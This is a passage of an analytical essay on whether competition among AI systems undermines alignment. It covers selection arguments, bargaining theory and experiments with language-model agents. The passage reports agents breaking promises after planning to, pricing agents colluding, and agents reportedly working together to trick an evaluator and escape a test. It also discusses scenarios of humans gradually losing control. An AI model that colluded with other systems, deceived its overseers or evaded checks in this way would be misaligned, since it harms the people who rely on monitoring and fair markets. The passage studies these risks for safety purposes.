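Shulman agreed with Christiano and added that a few governments are powerful enough to stop the process. He put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, and noted that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

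Shulman argued that AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe would tell leaders that unregulated AI could kill them along with everyone else. They would also help governments stop any company or AI system that tried to overthrow them. The leading powers are few enough to negotiate, and rich enough to accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. He acknowledged that this could change if AI allowed small firms or countries to match the superpowers before anyone could prevent it.

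Critch suspected that the change would be too gradual to alarm anybody. In his example, a faction in one of two rival cultures starts to put efficient business ahead of human values. The shift is subtle, so the leaders don't meet to regulate it. The faction makes its culture more productive, and by the time the other culture feels threatened, the first culture's leaders can no longer control the faction. The other culture then lets a similar faction grow.

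Aligned advisers should make this less likely, since they could notice a slow trend that busy politicians missed, but their advice also has to be correct. Another participant described governments that hand military decisions to loyal AI systems that are bad at judging which threats will start a war. Shulman expected systems that powerful to forecast the danger reasonably well. The participant replied that leaders might assume a system was good at military strategy because it was good at other things, especially if competition left them little time to check.

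Leaders can also ignore good advice. Shulman thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he considered it unlikely. In 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed coordinating the pace of development, but no government had imposed a common limit by November. However, politicians have reason to distrust warnings from companies that also want antitrust exemptions, and might take the same warning more seriously from an adviser they knew was loyal.

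Critch estimated a 10 per cent or greater chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. Both figures are personal judgements, and he said both had fallen significantly over the previous three years, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the dangers.

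### A one-off loss or slower growth

Whether a great power could afford to keep people in charge depends on whether doing so shrinks its economy once or slows its growth. Suppose two blocs start with economies of the same size, and only one keeps people in charge. The other grows at 5 per cent a year. The bloc that keeps people in charge either loses a tenth of its economy once and then grows equally fast, or loses nothing at first but grows more slowly.

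| What the careful bloc gives up | Its size relative to the rival after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent once, then 5 per cent growth | 90% | 90% |
| A little growth each year (4.9 instead of 5 per cent) | 91% | 62% |
| More growth each year (4 instead of 5 per cent) | 38% | 0.8% |

A loss of one percentage point a year is serious within a few generations, but a loss of a tenth of a point takes about a century to do as much damage as the one-off loss. If a bloc starts ten times as large as a rival and grows at 4 per cent a year while the rival grows at 5, the rival needs about 240 years to catch up. That supports Shulman, provided that nobody finds a way to grow much faster. A rival growing at 10 per cent would catch up in about 41 years.

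The same safeguard can either delay a bloc by a fixed time or reduce its growth rate. If a bloc checks each new technology for three months but otherwise keeps pace, it stays three months behind, which at 5 per cent annual growth makes it about 1.2 per cent smaller than its rival. If the checks slow the research itself, the bloc grows more slowly.

The cost of looking after people can also be fixed or grow with the economy. If it is a tenth of output today and stays fixed while the economy grows at 5 per cent a year, it will be less than 0.1 per cent of output after a century. But if people in one bloc always consume a tenth of output that an initially equal rival would reinvest, and growth is proportional to investment, the bloc will grow at 4.5 per cent a year and end the century at 62 per cent of its rival's size.

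Christiano expected the handicap to be small. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99 per cent and he saves 95, his share of the world's wealth will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If the percentages refer to income and wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is only about 31 per cent, which strengthens his point. He added that taxes usually move far more wealth than this from high savers to low savers, and that war can take wealth much faster.

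A bloc can have a smaller share of the world economy without its people losing control. After a century of 4 per cent growth, the slower bloc is about 50 times as rich as it was at the start. Its people lose control if the larger rival can seize their property or dictate their laws, so secure borders matter more to the bloc than matching its rival's growth. Christiano also thought the main dangers were war and insecure property rights.

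Critch accepted that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried more about the early years, when groups that care only about power might quickly outcompete the rest. Christiano asked what advantage those groups would have, since people who value human flourishing can also invest in gaining influence. Critch suggested that such people would often gain influence most easily by copying or buying into the power-seeking firms, and that those firms could coordinate well because they all wanted the same simple thing.

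Christiano objected that firms that each pursue their own profit don't want the same thing, and that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch replied that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both would benefit. But two firms with caring owners could make the same deal, so Critch needs to explain why the less aligned parts of a company would bargain better or spread faster. He argued that competition selects for speed and simplicity, and that human values are neither fast nor simple to pursue.

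### Does selection favour selfish systems?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues more broadly that natural selection will largely determine which AI systems become most influential, and that it will favour selfish ones. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it or others like it to spread, often at someone else's expense, even if it doesn't intend this. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs spreads its own genes without trying to.

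Evolution by natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three conditions. Companies will use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. For example, one company may tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

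A small advantage would be enough for the weaker rule to spread. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 has the weaker rule, and companies copy such agents 2 per cent more often in each generation. These agents will make up half the total after about 350 generations, or less than seven years if a generation lasts a week. But if companies prefer law-abiding agents by the same margin, perhaps because they fear lawsuits, the rule-breakers will become rarer just as quickly.

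The main reply to Hendrycks is that people do the selecting, so fierce competition between companies needn't produce aggressive AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders can choose docile and obedient animals, so the animals that reproduce most are the ones that suit people best. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but say that it differs from evolution in the wild in important ways. Engineers make large, deliberate changes and can partly predict the results. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, so a new system doesn't inherit its traits from just one or two parents.

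Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make superintelligent systems very dangerous in one case, if they escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves.

Three researchers objected in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that breeders can select only for what they can observe. They expect developers to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior because nobody will understand what happens inside. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a dog can't tell that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards, as a capable AI system might.

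Boudry also argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That isn't always true. Customers' ratings probably helped make an update to GPT-4o more flattering, and this didn't require the model to want anything. But OpenAI soon withdrew the update, which supports the comparison with domestication.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can escape a test and harm outsiders. A reader of Boudry's essay cited it as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral systems had already collapsed. But Hendrycks's argument requires successful systems to pass on their traits, and an agent can escape without reproducing. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would block the most direct route to such evolution.

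Some researchers expect AI systems to seek power because a system with almost any goal can pursue it better if it stays switched on and controls more resources. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, finds this argument weak and speculative. He takes the evolutionary argument more seriously because natural selection has already produced selfish creatures and could work in computers as well as in living things. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objects that the first argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

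The domestication reply is most convincing about how a system treats its owner. People breed guard dogs as well as lapdogs, and a company may well choose an agent obedient to its managers and ruthless toward everyone else. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers this case, since he says an AI system often behaves selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves a person without work. Selection by owners can therefore keep AI systems loyal while making the economy less and less useful to people who don't own any.

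### Can any agent copy the winning strategy?

Competition changes which values survive only if some values help their holders win. A patient agent might keep up by copying its most ruthless competitor and using the resources it gains for its own goals later. Someone who wants to build parks and someone who wants to make paperclips would then run the same factories for a century and differ only in what they made at the end. Christiano called the idea that agents with good values can compete this way the strategy-stealing assumption. If it holds, competition would not affect which values survive, and the values that AI systems start with could last indefinitely.

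The main reply is that an agent with particular goals has to make sure its successors share them, while an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can skip this work. Suppose AI systems redesign themselves once a year, and a careful bloc stops for a week to check each new design. It loses about 2 per cent of its working time, so it might grow at 4.9 per cent a year instead of 5 and still be 91 per cent of its rival's size after a century. But if the systems redesign themselves every week and each check still takes a week, the bloc grows half as fast, and after a century it is only 9 per cent of its rival's size.

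AI could make such checks easier, because digital systems can copy themselves exactly and may be able to inspect one another's reasoning in a way that people can't. But they can also change their own design far more drastically than a person can, which gives them more to check. Copying a competitor's strategy therefore works well when values are easy to preserve, but poorly when competitors constantly adopt designs that nobody understands.

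The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered further exceptions in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He expects AI to eventually outcompete human workers at almost every job. That doesn't have to defeat human values, because people can direct work they don't do themselves, as parents do when they hire a guard to protect their children. He is also fairly hopeful about arms races and similar contests that leave everyone worse off, because every party has a reason to negotiate an end to them.

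His harder case involves what he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy would let a civilisation reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted to build something there, even just paperclips, wouldn't do this and would gladly agree with others not to. A locust would burn the galaxy and refuse any agreement to stop, because it wants to burn resources. Hendrycks describes a similar end point, in which systems that can edit their own values come to value only their own spread.

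Less exotic values can also be a handicap. An agent that refuses to lie has fewer options than one willing to lie. One that protects fragile human bodies has more to defend, and one that stops to ask whether its strategy causes suffering may act more slowly than one that doesn't. In each case, copying the winning strategy would mean giving up some of what the agent cares about.

One reply to Carlsmith is that such handicaps may not matter if defence is easy, because a faster-growing competitor could then take unclaimed resources but not what others already held. Carlsmith says people often tell him that defenders will have the advantage in space, but he doesn't share their confidence. It would also help if every AI system served an owner, because locusts would then appear only if somebody wanted them or allowed a system to drift that far, though one reckless owner might be enough for that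 to happen.

Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might not be worthless, because they would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and fight wars, and intelligence might bring consciousness. Still, he thinks unrestrained competition has a high enough chance of being terrible that the best futures would probably require some limits on it. Somebody would have to prevent people from creating locust-like systems, or stop such systems from growing. That might require close control over reproduction, technology and military power, and competition could continue unseen between parts of the organisation in charge. Carlsmith finds such control frightening too, because it could lead to tyranny or to a society that stops learning.

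## Can cooperative AI systems outcompete others by making deals?

A cooperative AI system can find, make and keep agreements that leave every party better off. In Kosoy's summary, such systems gain so much from deals with one another that they outcompete other systems even on capability, and the deals keep them aligned. Cooperative systems could well outcompete others once there are enough of them and something makes them keep their agreements, but the deals would protect alignment only if they required it.

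### Where the gains come from

Trade is the most familiar way to gain from a deal. Suppose one company's system takes one hour to write a program and three to test it, while another company's system takes three hours to write it and one to test it. Working alone, each finishes a program every four hours. If the first does all the writing and the second does all the testing, together they finish a program every hour, which doubles their combined output.

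Companies can also pool data and computing power. Two hospitals that have each seen 50 cases of a rare disease could train a better diagnostic system on all 100. Two companies that are busy at different hours could share chips that would otherwise stand idle.

Avoiding conflict saves both sides money they couldn't recover even by winning. If two companies dispute a contract worth $10 million, and each has an even chance of winning and would spend $3 million on lawyers, each expects to end up with $2 million. An even split would give each $5 million. They may still fight if both are overconfident, since a company that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning expects $6 million from going to court. AI systems that could credibly show each other their evidence would have less to disagree about.

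Deals can also limit wasteful racing. In the earlier toy contest, if both firms could keep their spending on speed to a token amount, each would expect a payoff of almost 0.5 instead of 0.33.

Only some of these gains help the partners compete with outsiders. Trade and pooling make the partners' products better or cheaper, which supports the claim that cooperative systems win on capability. An agreement to limit racing puts them at a disadvantage if a serious competitor stays out, because that competitor can overtake everyone who signed.

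### Coase's bargaining result

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can sometimes bargain to end harms that one of them imposes on another. Suppose a company saves $100 a day by running its delivery agents without a safeguard, and this costs a neighbour $150 a day. If the neighbour has the right to stop it, the company would have to pay at least $150 a day to continue, which is more than it saves. If the company has the right to continue, the neighbour can pay it $125 a day to stop. The harm ends either way, and the initial rights determine only who pays. If the harm were only $60 a day, it would continue either way.

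*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) gives a version of this result that is valid as economic logic. If agents are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will allocate resources efficiently whoever has the rights at the start. The allocation will be the same whoever starts with the rights only if what people would pay also doesn't depend on how rich they are. For example, a neighbour with only $80 can't buy off the company, so the harm ends only if the neighbour has the right to stop it.

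*Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) lists two further conditions. Each side must know what the deal is worth to the other, and people must not value a right more just because they already have it. If the company wrongly thinks the neighbour would pay $200 and demands $180, they will miss a deal that would benefit both.

Coase didn't expect the real world to meet these conditions. According to Medema, he used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to criticise the economic theory of his day. He had already accepted in 1959 that large numbers of people and incomplete information could make negotiation too expensive, which strengthens the case for regulation.

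AI agents could come closer to the conditions than people do. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to greatly reduce the cost of finding partners, communicating and making contracts. They warn that markets of such agents could still work badly if deals affect people outside them, if agents are imperfectly aligned, or if some parties know more than others.

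Easy negotiation isn't enough to secure cooperation if the parties gain by breaking their word. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is good for them as a group, because each firm's automation harms the others through the product market. Even when negotiation is free, each firm still does better by automating more, whatever the others have agreed to. As in the dilemma of the two developers, the firms need a way to make their agreement binding.

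### How many cooperative systems does it take?

Even with binding deals, cooperative systems need partners. Suppose a system earns 1.0 from an ordinary dealing and 1.2 from a dealing in which both sides are cooperative. Staying aligned costs 0.1. If a share p of the systems it meets are cooperative, a cooperative aligned system earns

1.0 + 0.2p − 0.1

on average. An uncooperative system that skips the alignment cost earns 1.0. The cooperative aligned system comes out ahead only if p is more than one half. In general, p has to exceed the alignment tax divided by the gain from cooperation. If the tax fell to 0.02, one cooperative partner in ten would be enough to break even, but if the gain were less than 0.1, no number of partners would make up for the original tax.

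| Share of cooperative systems among those met | Uncooperative and unaligned | Cooperative and aligned | Cooperative and unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

If companies copy whatever earns most, cooperative aligned systems will lose ground to uncooperative ones when they make up less than half of all systems, and gain ground when they make up more. But they can gain ground even as a minority by choosing their partners. If only a tenth of all systems are cooperative, but 60 per cent of their dealings are with each other, they earn 1.02. A marketplace that admitted only cooperative systems could let them find each other this often.

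The last column shows a bigger problem. A cooperative system that skips the alignment cost earns 0.1 more than an aligned one, no matter how many partners it has. Competition would then make cooperation more common without making systems more aligned.

Aligned systems could respond by giving the better terms only to other aligned systems. But the excluded systems can still deal with one another. Suppose all systems are cooperative and each group deals on good terms only with its own members. The aligned group then comes out ahead only if it makes up more than three quarters of all systems.

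Aligned systems must also be able to tell which systems belong to their group. Suppose nearly every system is aligned and earns 1.1, and one unaligned system pretends to be aligned. If its partners detect it, they give it ordinary terms. The pretender earns more than an aligned system unless its partners detect it more than half the time. If they also fine it 0.8 when they detect it, they need to do so only slightly more than one time in ten.

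### Making promises binding

Repeated dealings are one way to enforce a promise. In the two-developer example, a developer that breaks the agreement gains 2 points once but risks losing 4 in every later round. That threat is enough to deter a breach if each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. If breaches are hard to spot, the relationship has to last longer or detection has to improve. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, the agreement holds if the rival has at least a one in eight chance of noticing each breach.

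Developers can also make a conditional commitment, which binds one developer only if the other is bound too. Suppose each developer hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program. A matching program is careful if the other program is identical to it, and careless otherwise. The table below lists A's payoff first.

| | B is always careful | B is always careless | B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
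| A is always careful | 8, 8 | 3, 10 | 3, 10 |
| A is always careless | 10, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A matches | 10, 3 | 4, 4 | 8, 8 |

If both developers submit the matching program, each gets 8. A developer that switched alone would get 4 with a careless program or 3 with a careful one, so neither developer has a reason to change. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. McAfee and Rubinstein had earlier discussed programs that can reproduce their own source code, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

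Two careless programs are also an equilibrium, so developers may not reach a deal even when one is possible. But a developer that switches from a careless program to a matching one never does worse, and it does better if its rival also switches.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "program" could also be a company's bylaws or a government's constitution. For example, a developer's bylaws could require a safety test as long as its rival's bylaws require the same test and nobody can secretly change either document.

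### Programs that understand each other

The matching program is fragile, because changing a single comment in the code would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Open-source game theory, the study of programs that read one another's source code, offers less fragile versions. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so a program that always defects can't exploit it.

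Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the allowed proofs are long enough, as Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. This case is less obvious because each program seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The limit on proof length makes the full argument more complicated.

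Programs can also simulate each other, which is an easier approach when systems are hard to interpret. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs may start a chain of nested simulations, but the chain ends when one copy cooperates outright, and every copy above it then cooperates too. With ε at 5 per cent and the payoffs in the table, a developer using this program would get 8 against another copy of it. A careless rival would average only 4.3 against it.

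The method may not work with more than two programs, because the number of simulations can keep growing. If each program has to simulate two others, and ε is again 5 per cent, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. AI developers would need a more complicated program, since several companies compete.

These methods also don't determine which deal developers should make. Programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than it could guarantee itself. In the table, one such outcome has A always careful and B careless half the time, which gives A 5.5 and B 9. Both do better than they would with two careless programs, but A would prefer an equal deal. If each submits a program that insists on its preferred division, they may reach no deal.

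Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, and nobody can prove much about their behavior by reading their parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) therefore uses language models as approximate readers of other agents' strategies. These models can make mistakes, and other agents can try to fool them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play by submitting programs. Some programs were cooperative, but others only maximized payoffs or were deceptive.

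Partial knowledge of another program can still help cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to programs that have only a belief about which program they face, perhaps because they know its model family or can ask it questions. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last and the amount that spread when successful programs became more common.

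A deal about alignment is harder to verify than one about a single action. A program in these games only has to show that it will cooperate in one known situation. An AI system would have to show that it does what its owner wants across many tasks, including when nobody is checking. The parties would probably have to settle for conditions they can inspect, such as training records, tests and the amount of human oversight. If those conditions are poor substitutes for alignment, competition will favour systems that meet them with little effort.

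### What language models do when they can make deals

Experiments show that the rules of a game strongly affect whether language models cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to defect. Each model played with every other and was told to maximise its own points. Without added rules to encourage cooperation, the recent models nearly always defected. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most games.

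The researchers then added four arrangements that can, in theory, sustain cooperation. Under repetition, the same players met again with 80 per cent probability after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see each new partner's history. Under mediation, they could let a third party choose for them, and under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

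| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation | 23 to 32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

The last column shows the results of simulating 1,000 steps in which better-scoring models became more common. Without an arrangement, selection removed what little cooperation there was, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it made cooperation almost universal. This is the best experimental support for the claim that incentives favour cooperative systems if something outside the systems enforces their deals.

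But *CoopEval* did not impose an alignment tax on any model. The models cooperated because it earned them points, and in their written reasoning they mostly mentioned their own gains. An unaligned system could reason the same way. Bargaining also benefited some models much more than others. Under contracts, one version of Gemini averaged 114, more than the score for full cooperation, because players could collect payments from one another. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes too nice, averaged 56.

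In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models write contracts in a board game. Two copies of the same model had to cross coloured squares, and each had mostly chips of its own colour. They could promise to spend chips on each other's moves later. Without contracts, they did not keep 32 per cent of these promises, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

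A contract that the game software enforced raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with such a contract and 61 per cent without one. With a contract in ordinary language, both reached it only 46 per cent of the time. Players with these contracts then proposed fewer trades, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

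On boards where only one player needed help, the software-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Kosoy's summary assumes that deals give cooperative systems an advantage, so even a strong company would have a reason to make them, but these models seldom found deals that gave the stronger side a reason to sign. Most models played each board only once with each kind of contract, and always against themselves, so better or more varied negotiators might do better.

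### Do agents keep their word?

Without enforcement, language models often break promises to each other. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models publicly announced actions in six one-round games, then let them choose privately what to do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the models did not choose the announcements, so they may not have treated them as their own promises. Some departures also left the group no worse off.

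In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (2026), three models played ten rounds, writing down a private plan before choosing what to announce. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to. In the games with the most deception, this was true in more than 90 per cent of cases. The same model could be completely honest in one game and almost always break its word in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round.

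Even a model that doesn't intend to cheat can be an unreliable partner. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise things they cannot do. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models would drop a promise when anyone told them to, not just the person they had promised. Giving the models an explicit rule about who could release them helped. An agent could also keep its own record of its commitments.

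Models aren't consistently selfish, either. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), several models contributed the same amount to a group effort whether the risk of failure was high or low. No model stopped contributing when its partners' behavior made every contribution a loss. Such generosity gives partners no reason to keep a deal, because they get the contribution anyway.

More capable or better-informed models don't necessarily cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason cooperated less in a game about contributing to a common fund. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven models in games lasting up to 500 rounds and found that remembering more of the past reduced cooperation. In *CoopEval*, a longer history was also associated with less cooperation when players changed partners, but made little difference when they kept the same one. *Super-additive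 Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) suggests that rivalry can help. For two of three models, combining repeated play with competition between groups sustained cooperation within groups.

These results may soon be outdated, because developers have since released stronger models. But they show that whether a model cooperates depends on its partners, the game and especially whether anyone enforces its promises. A company therefore can't instill cooperation once and count on it in every setting.

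### Deals at other people's expense

A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm others. If two shops' pricing agents both keep prices high, the shops gain and their customers pay more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both competitors in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Drivers paid more, though the evidence doesn't show that the programs made an agreement.

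Language models can reach similar outcomes. In work by Fish and colleagues, discussed in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In another experiment, described in *Institutional AI* (2026), simulated firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating. Collusion generally becomes harder with more firms, but so does any other agreement that depends on everyone's restraint.

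Cooperation between AI systems can also weaken human oversight. Some safety methods have one system check another's work, and these methods fail if the two systems cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent collusion. They read their finding about transparency partly as a warning, because the same openness that helps systems make good deals could help them deceive the people in charge. They also cite reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator during the Hugging Face incidents, and that some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

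A properly aligned system might refuse any deal that harms its owner and still make one that harms other people, as when a shop's pricing agent agrees with competitors to fix prices. The shop's customers need their own agents in the negotiations, or laws against such deals. Coase's result has the same limitation, since it doesn't protect people who can't take part in the bargaining.

The board game gives some support to Critch's view that bargaining works better for simple goals than for human values. Software could enforce a promise to pay for a particular square, but contracts in ordinary language led to worse results than having no contracts. Shahidi and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can easily represent a person selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed. A buyer is harder to represent because they may care about dozens of things, from the school to the style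 of the house. Agents that represent simple aims may therefore make good deals sooner than agents that represent complex ones.

But people don't always have to agree on values to make a deal. Two groups with very different ideas of a good life can divide land or money and each use its share as it likes. Shahidi and colleagues' house buyer can also set a price limit without listing everything that makes a house pleasant. Critch's objection is stronger when people have to share the result, as with clean air or the rules for developing AI. He regards smart contracts, agreements that software carries out automatically, as an early example of technology that could help.

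AI researcher Beren Millidge has suggested that competition may often lead to cooperation, but that this cooperation needn't include humans or preserve values we would consider good. Another participant in the discussion observed that evolution produced cooperation mainly among humans of similar power, and that other species have fared much worse. Hunters have little reason to cooperate with buffalo, for example, because they can take most of what they want by force.

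The best answer to Millidge is that people could take part through AI systems that represent them. A person with a capable and loyal agent is in a much better position than a buffalo, even if they can't follow the negotiations. People would also start with valuable property, and systems that respected property rights would have to pay to use it. Both advantages depend on alignment and enforceable rights. If deals reward systems for becoming less loyal to their owners, people could gradually lose their representatives even as the systems got better at cooperating with each other.

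### Would uncooperative systems be easy to regulate?

According to Kosoy's summary, regulating uncooperative systems should be fairly easy because they have little competitive edge. In the threshold example, this is true only after cooperation has become common. If 80 per cent of systems are cooperative, an uncooperative one earns 1.0 and a cooperative aligned one earns 1.06, so few companies would object to a ban, but they would also have less need for it. If only 20 per cent are cooperative, the uncooperative system has the advantage, so its owner has a reason to lobby against a ban.

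A temporary subsidy could help cooperative systems reach the halfway point. If 30 per cent of systems are cooperative, an aligned one earns 0.96, so a subsidy slightly above 0.04 per dealing would put it ahead. The government could end the subsidy once more than half of systems were cooperative. But it would have to pay only aligned systems, or unaligned cooperative ones would collect the money too.

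A rule against uncooperative systems also would not prevent the most profitable way to cut corners, which is to build systems that cooperate but don't stay aligned. In the example, companies would gain 0.1 from doing this however common cooperation became, so regulators would be working against market incentives. They would have to check alignment itself, which is as difficult for them as it is for the parties to a deal.

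Regulators would also have to distinguish good cooperation from collusion. Two pricing agents that refuse to undercut each other are cooperating, and a carelessly written law requiring cooperation could require this even though competition law forbids it. Regulators would need to check the agents' prices as well as their written reasoning to catch collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models as pricing agents and found that honest reasoning wasn't associated with competitive prices.

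Enforcing useful agreements may be easier than banning uncooperative systems. Courts already enforce contracts between companies, and a law could let AI agents make binding promises within limits set by their owners. Companies would have reason to support this law because it would let them make profitable deals that they can't trust each other to keep today. To protect alignment, the law would also have to make owners liable for harm to outsiders and let independent inspectors check that the systems met the safety terms of their contracts.

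## Must cooperation be designed in, or would aligned systems arrange it themselves?

Critch wants researchers to work out how AI systems should bargain before the economy depends on them. Kosoy replied that if people solve single-single alignment, their systems can do this work for them. She may well be right about much of the technical detail. But aligned systems can't help until they exist and bargain competently, and before then people or AI systems could make mistakes that are hard to reverse.

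### Delegating the design

Kosoy argued that if a company's AI system is loyal but poor at making and keeping deals, the company could ask it to design a cooperative one. If deals are as profitable as they are in the argument she reconstructed, a loyal system should suggest this unprompted. She thought it plausible that solving cooperation would require nothing beyond single-single alignment, though she wanted more research.

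Another participant asked why Critch's automated managers wouldn't do the same. A manager could propose a coordination plan to its board and then approach other companies, where many managers would have reached the same conclusion independently.

In Critch's story the boards have already given up such conversations, and he also mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to bargains between boards. Neither reason seems strong enough. A loyal manager that no longer asks its board about routine decisions would still interrupt it to warn of a disaster. If the law forbids a private agreement, the company can ask the government for a common rule.

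### When does it pay to become cooperative?

Kosoy added that uncooperative systems have reason to turn themselves into cooperative ones, even if they think it only slightly likely that their peers will. Let p be the chance that a peer has changed too, b the gain from cooperating with it, and c the cost of changing. Changing pays if

p × b > c.

If p is 0.05, b is 40 and c is 1, the expected gain is 2, twice the loss from changing. Changing would still be worthwhile at any p above 0.025. The peers can make the same calculation, so a system that understands this should raise its estimate of p. If changing involves no loss, any p above 0 is enough, as with the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

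The inequality assumes that systems can verify each other's change. Suppose each changed system recognises the other's change only 60 per cent of the time, and they cooperate only when both recognise it. The expected gain then falls from 2 to 0.72, which is less than the cost. To break even, each would have to recognise the other's change about 71 per cent of the time.

It also assumes that unchanged peers can't exploit a system that has changed. A conditional cooperator is supposed to cooperate only with other cooperators, but it may be fooled. If it loses 20 each time, the change is no longer worthwhile once about 5 per cent of unchanged peers can fool it.

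The gain also has to be large. In the earlier example of two developers, each gets only 4 points more when both are careful than when both are careless. If changing loses a developer 1 point, p has to be above 25 per cent.

Finally, trade needs only one partner, but a limit on racing may need every serious competitor to accept it. If three rivals each have an independent 5 per cent chance of changing, the chance that all three change is 1 in 8,000. If b is still 40, each rival would have to be at least 29 per cent likely to change for the limit to be worthwhile. Kosoy's argument is therefore more convincing for trade than for agreements to slow a race.

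A system aligned with its owner shouldn't rewrite its own bargaining rules without permission, so p also depends on what the owners of rival systems will allow.

### Coordination before the systems are ready

Shulman also thought that AI could do much of the work. He doubted that technical research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems that affect one another's results, would be especially helpful, because aligned systems could do that research themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, among the humans developing the systems.

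Suppose alignment research needs three more years, but the leading developers will be able to build a dangerous system in two. They would have to agree on a year's delay themselves, because no aligned system would exist yet to negotiate it for them. They could ask their existing systems for advice, but they would have less reason to trust it than advice from an aligned system, particularly on whether those existing systems were safe to deploy.

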